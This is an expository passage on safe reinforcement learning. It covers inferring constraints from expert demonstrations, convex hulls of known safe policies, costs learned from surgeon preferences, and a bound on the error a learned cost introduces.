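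Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, so these methods usually assume that the reward is known. They also commonly assume that an expert chooses among permitted routes at random, with higher-reward routes more likely. In a simple version, a route's probability is proportional to e^(reward).

Experts reveal a constraint most clearly when they give up reward to respect it. Suppose a direct route is worth 10, a detour is worth 8, and ten experts all take the detour. If both routes were permitted, each expert would take the detour with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, and the chance of all ten doing so would be less than one in a billion, so a ban on the direct route is a much better explanation. If the routes were worth the same and both permitted, that chance would be about one in a thousand, so the evidence for a ban would be weaker.

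Constraints inferred from expert demonstrations are only as reliable as the assumed reward. If experts avoid a permitted direct route because it is bumpy, and the assumed reward ignores comfort, the agent will wrongly infer that the route is forbidden and be too cautious. The opposite error, missing a real constraint, is more dangerous. It occurs when the experts had no reason to enter a forbidden region, so their behaviour doesn't show whether the region is forbidden or just not worth visiting. An agent with a new task may have a reason to enter it.

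In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) address part of this uncertainty by learning a probability distribution over possible constraints instead of a single best guess. To test such methods, they designed the constraints and trained artificial experts to obey them, so the inferred constraints could be checked against the true ones. These tests do not show whether the methods can recover rules that human experts follow but cannot state.

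Another approach infers safety from policies already known to be safe, without specifying the constraint. Suppose one safe policy averages a force of 2 and a speed of 6, and another averages a force of 4 and a speed of 2. If every relevant cost is a weighted sum of force and speed, any policy that averages a force of 3 and a speed of 4 must also be safe, because its cost lies halfway between theirs. This holds for any weights and any number of constraints. The same reasoning covers every weighted average of known safe policies, and the set of these averages is called their *convex hull*.

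That addresses the problem of unlisted harms unusually directly, but it covers only average costs and only harms that the chosen features capture. Beuret describes an approximation for surgical images, where computing the exact region is impractical. The approximation loses the guarantee and needs examples of unsafe behaviour, which hospitals have good reason not to produce.

Beuret therefore prefers to ask surgeons which of two recorded movements is safer. Several models learn a cost from the answers, and the planner uses the highest prediction, so if three models predict costs of 2, 3 and 7, it uses 7. As in the earlier methods, there is a trusted starting point, here the recorded operations, and the planner assumes the worst where predictions differ. If all the recordings are safe, though, the models may all predict too low a cost in places the recordings never cover. Surgeons may also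 mix several concerns in one answer, such as stress on tissue and the length of the operation. Beuret lists tests with real expert preferences as future work.

A learned cost also weakens any theorem that uses it. If it underestimates the true cost by at most ε at every step, a policy that meets the limit d on the learned cost has a true expected cost of at most

d + ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 per step allows an excess of 10. The bound requires ε to cover every state the new policy visits, and optimisation tends to lead the policy towards states where the learned cost is too low. The developer would need to know how wrong the model can be in those states, where the experts provided the least data.
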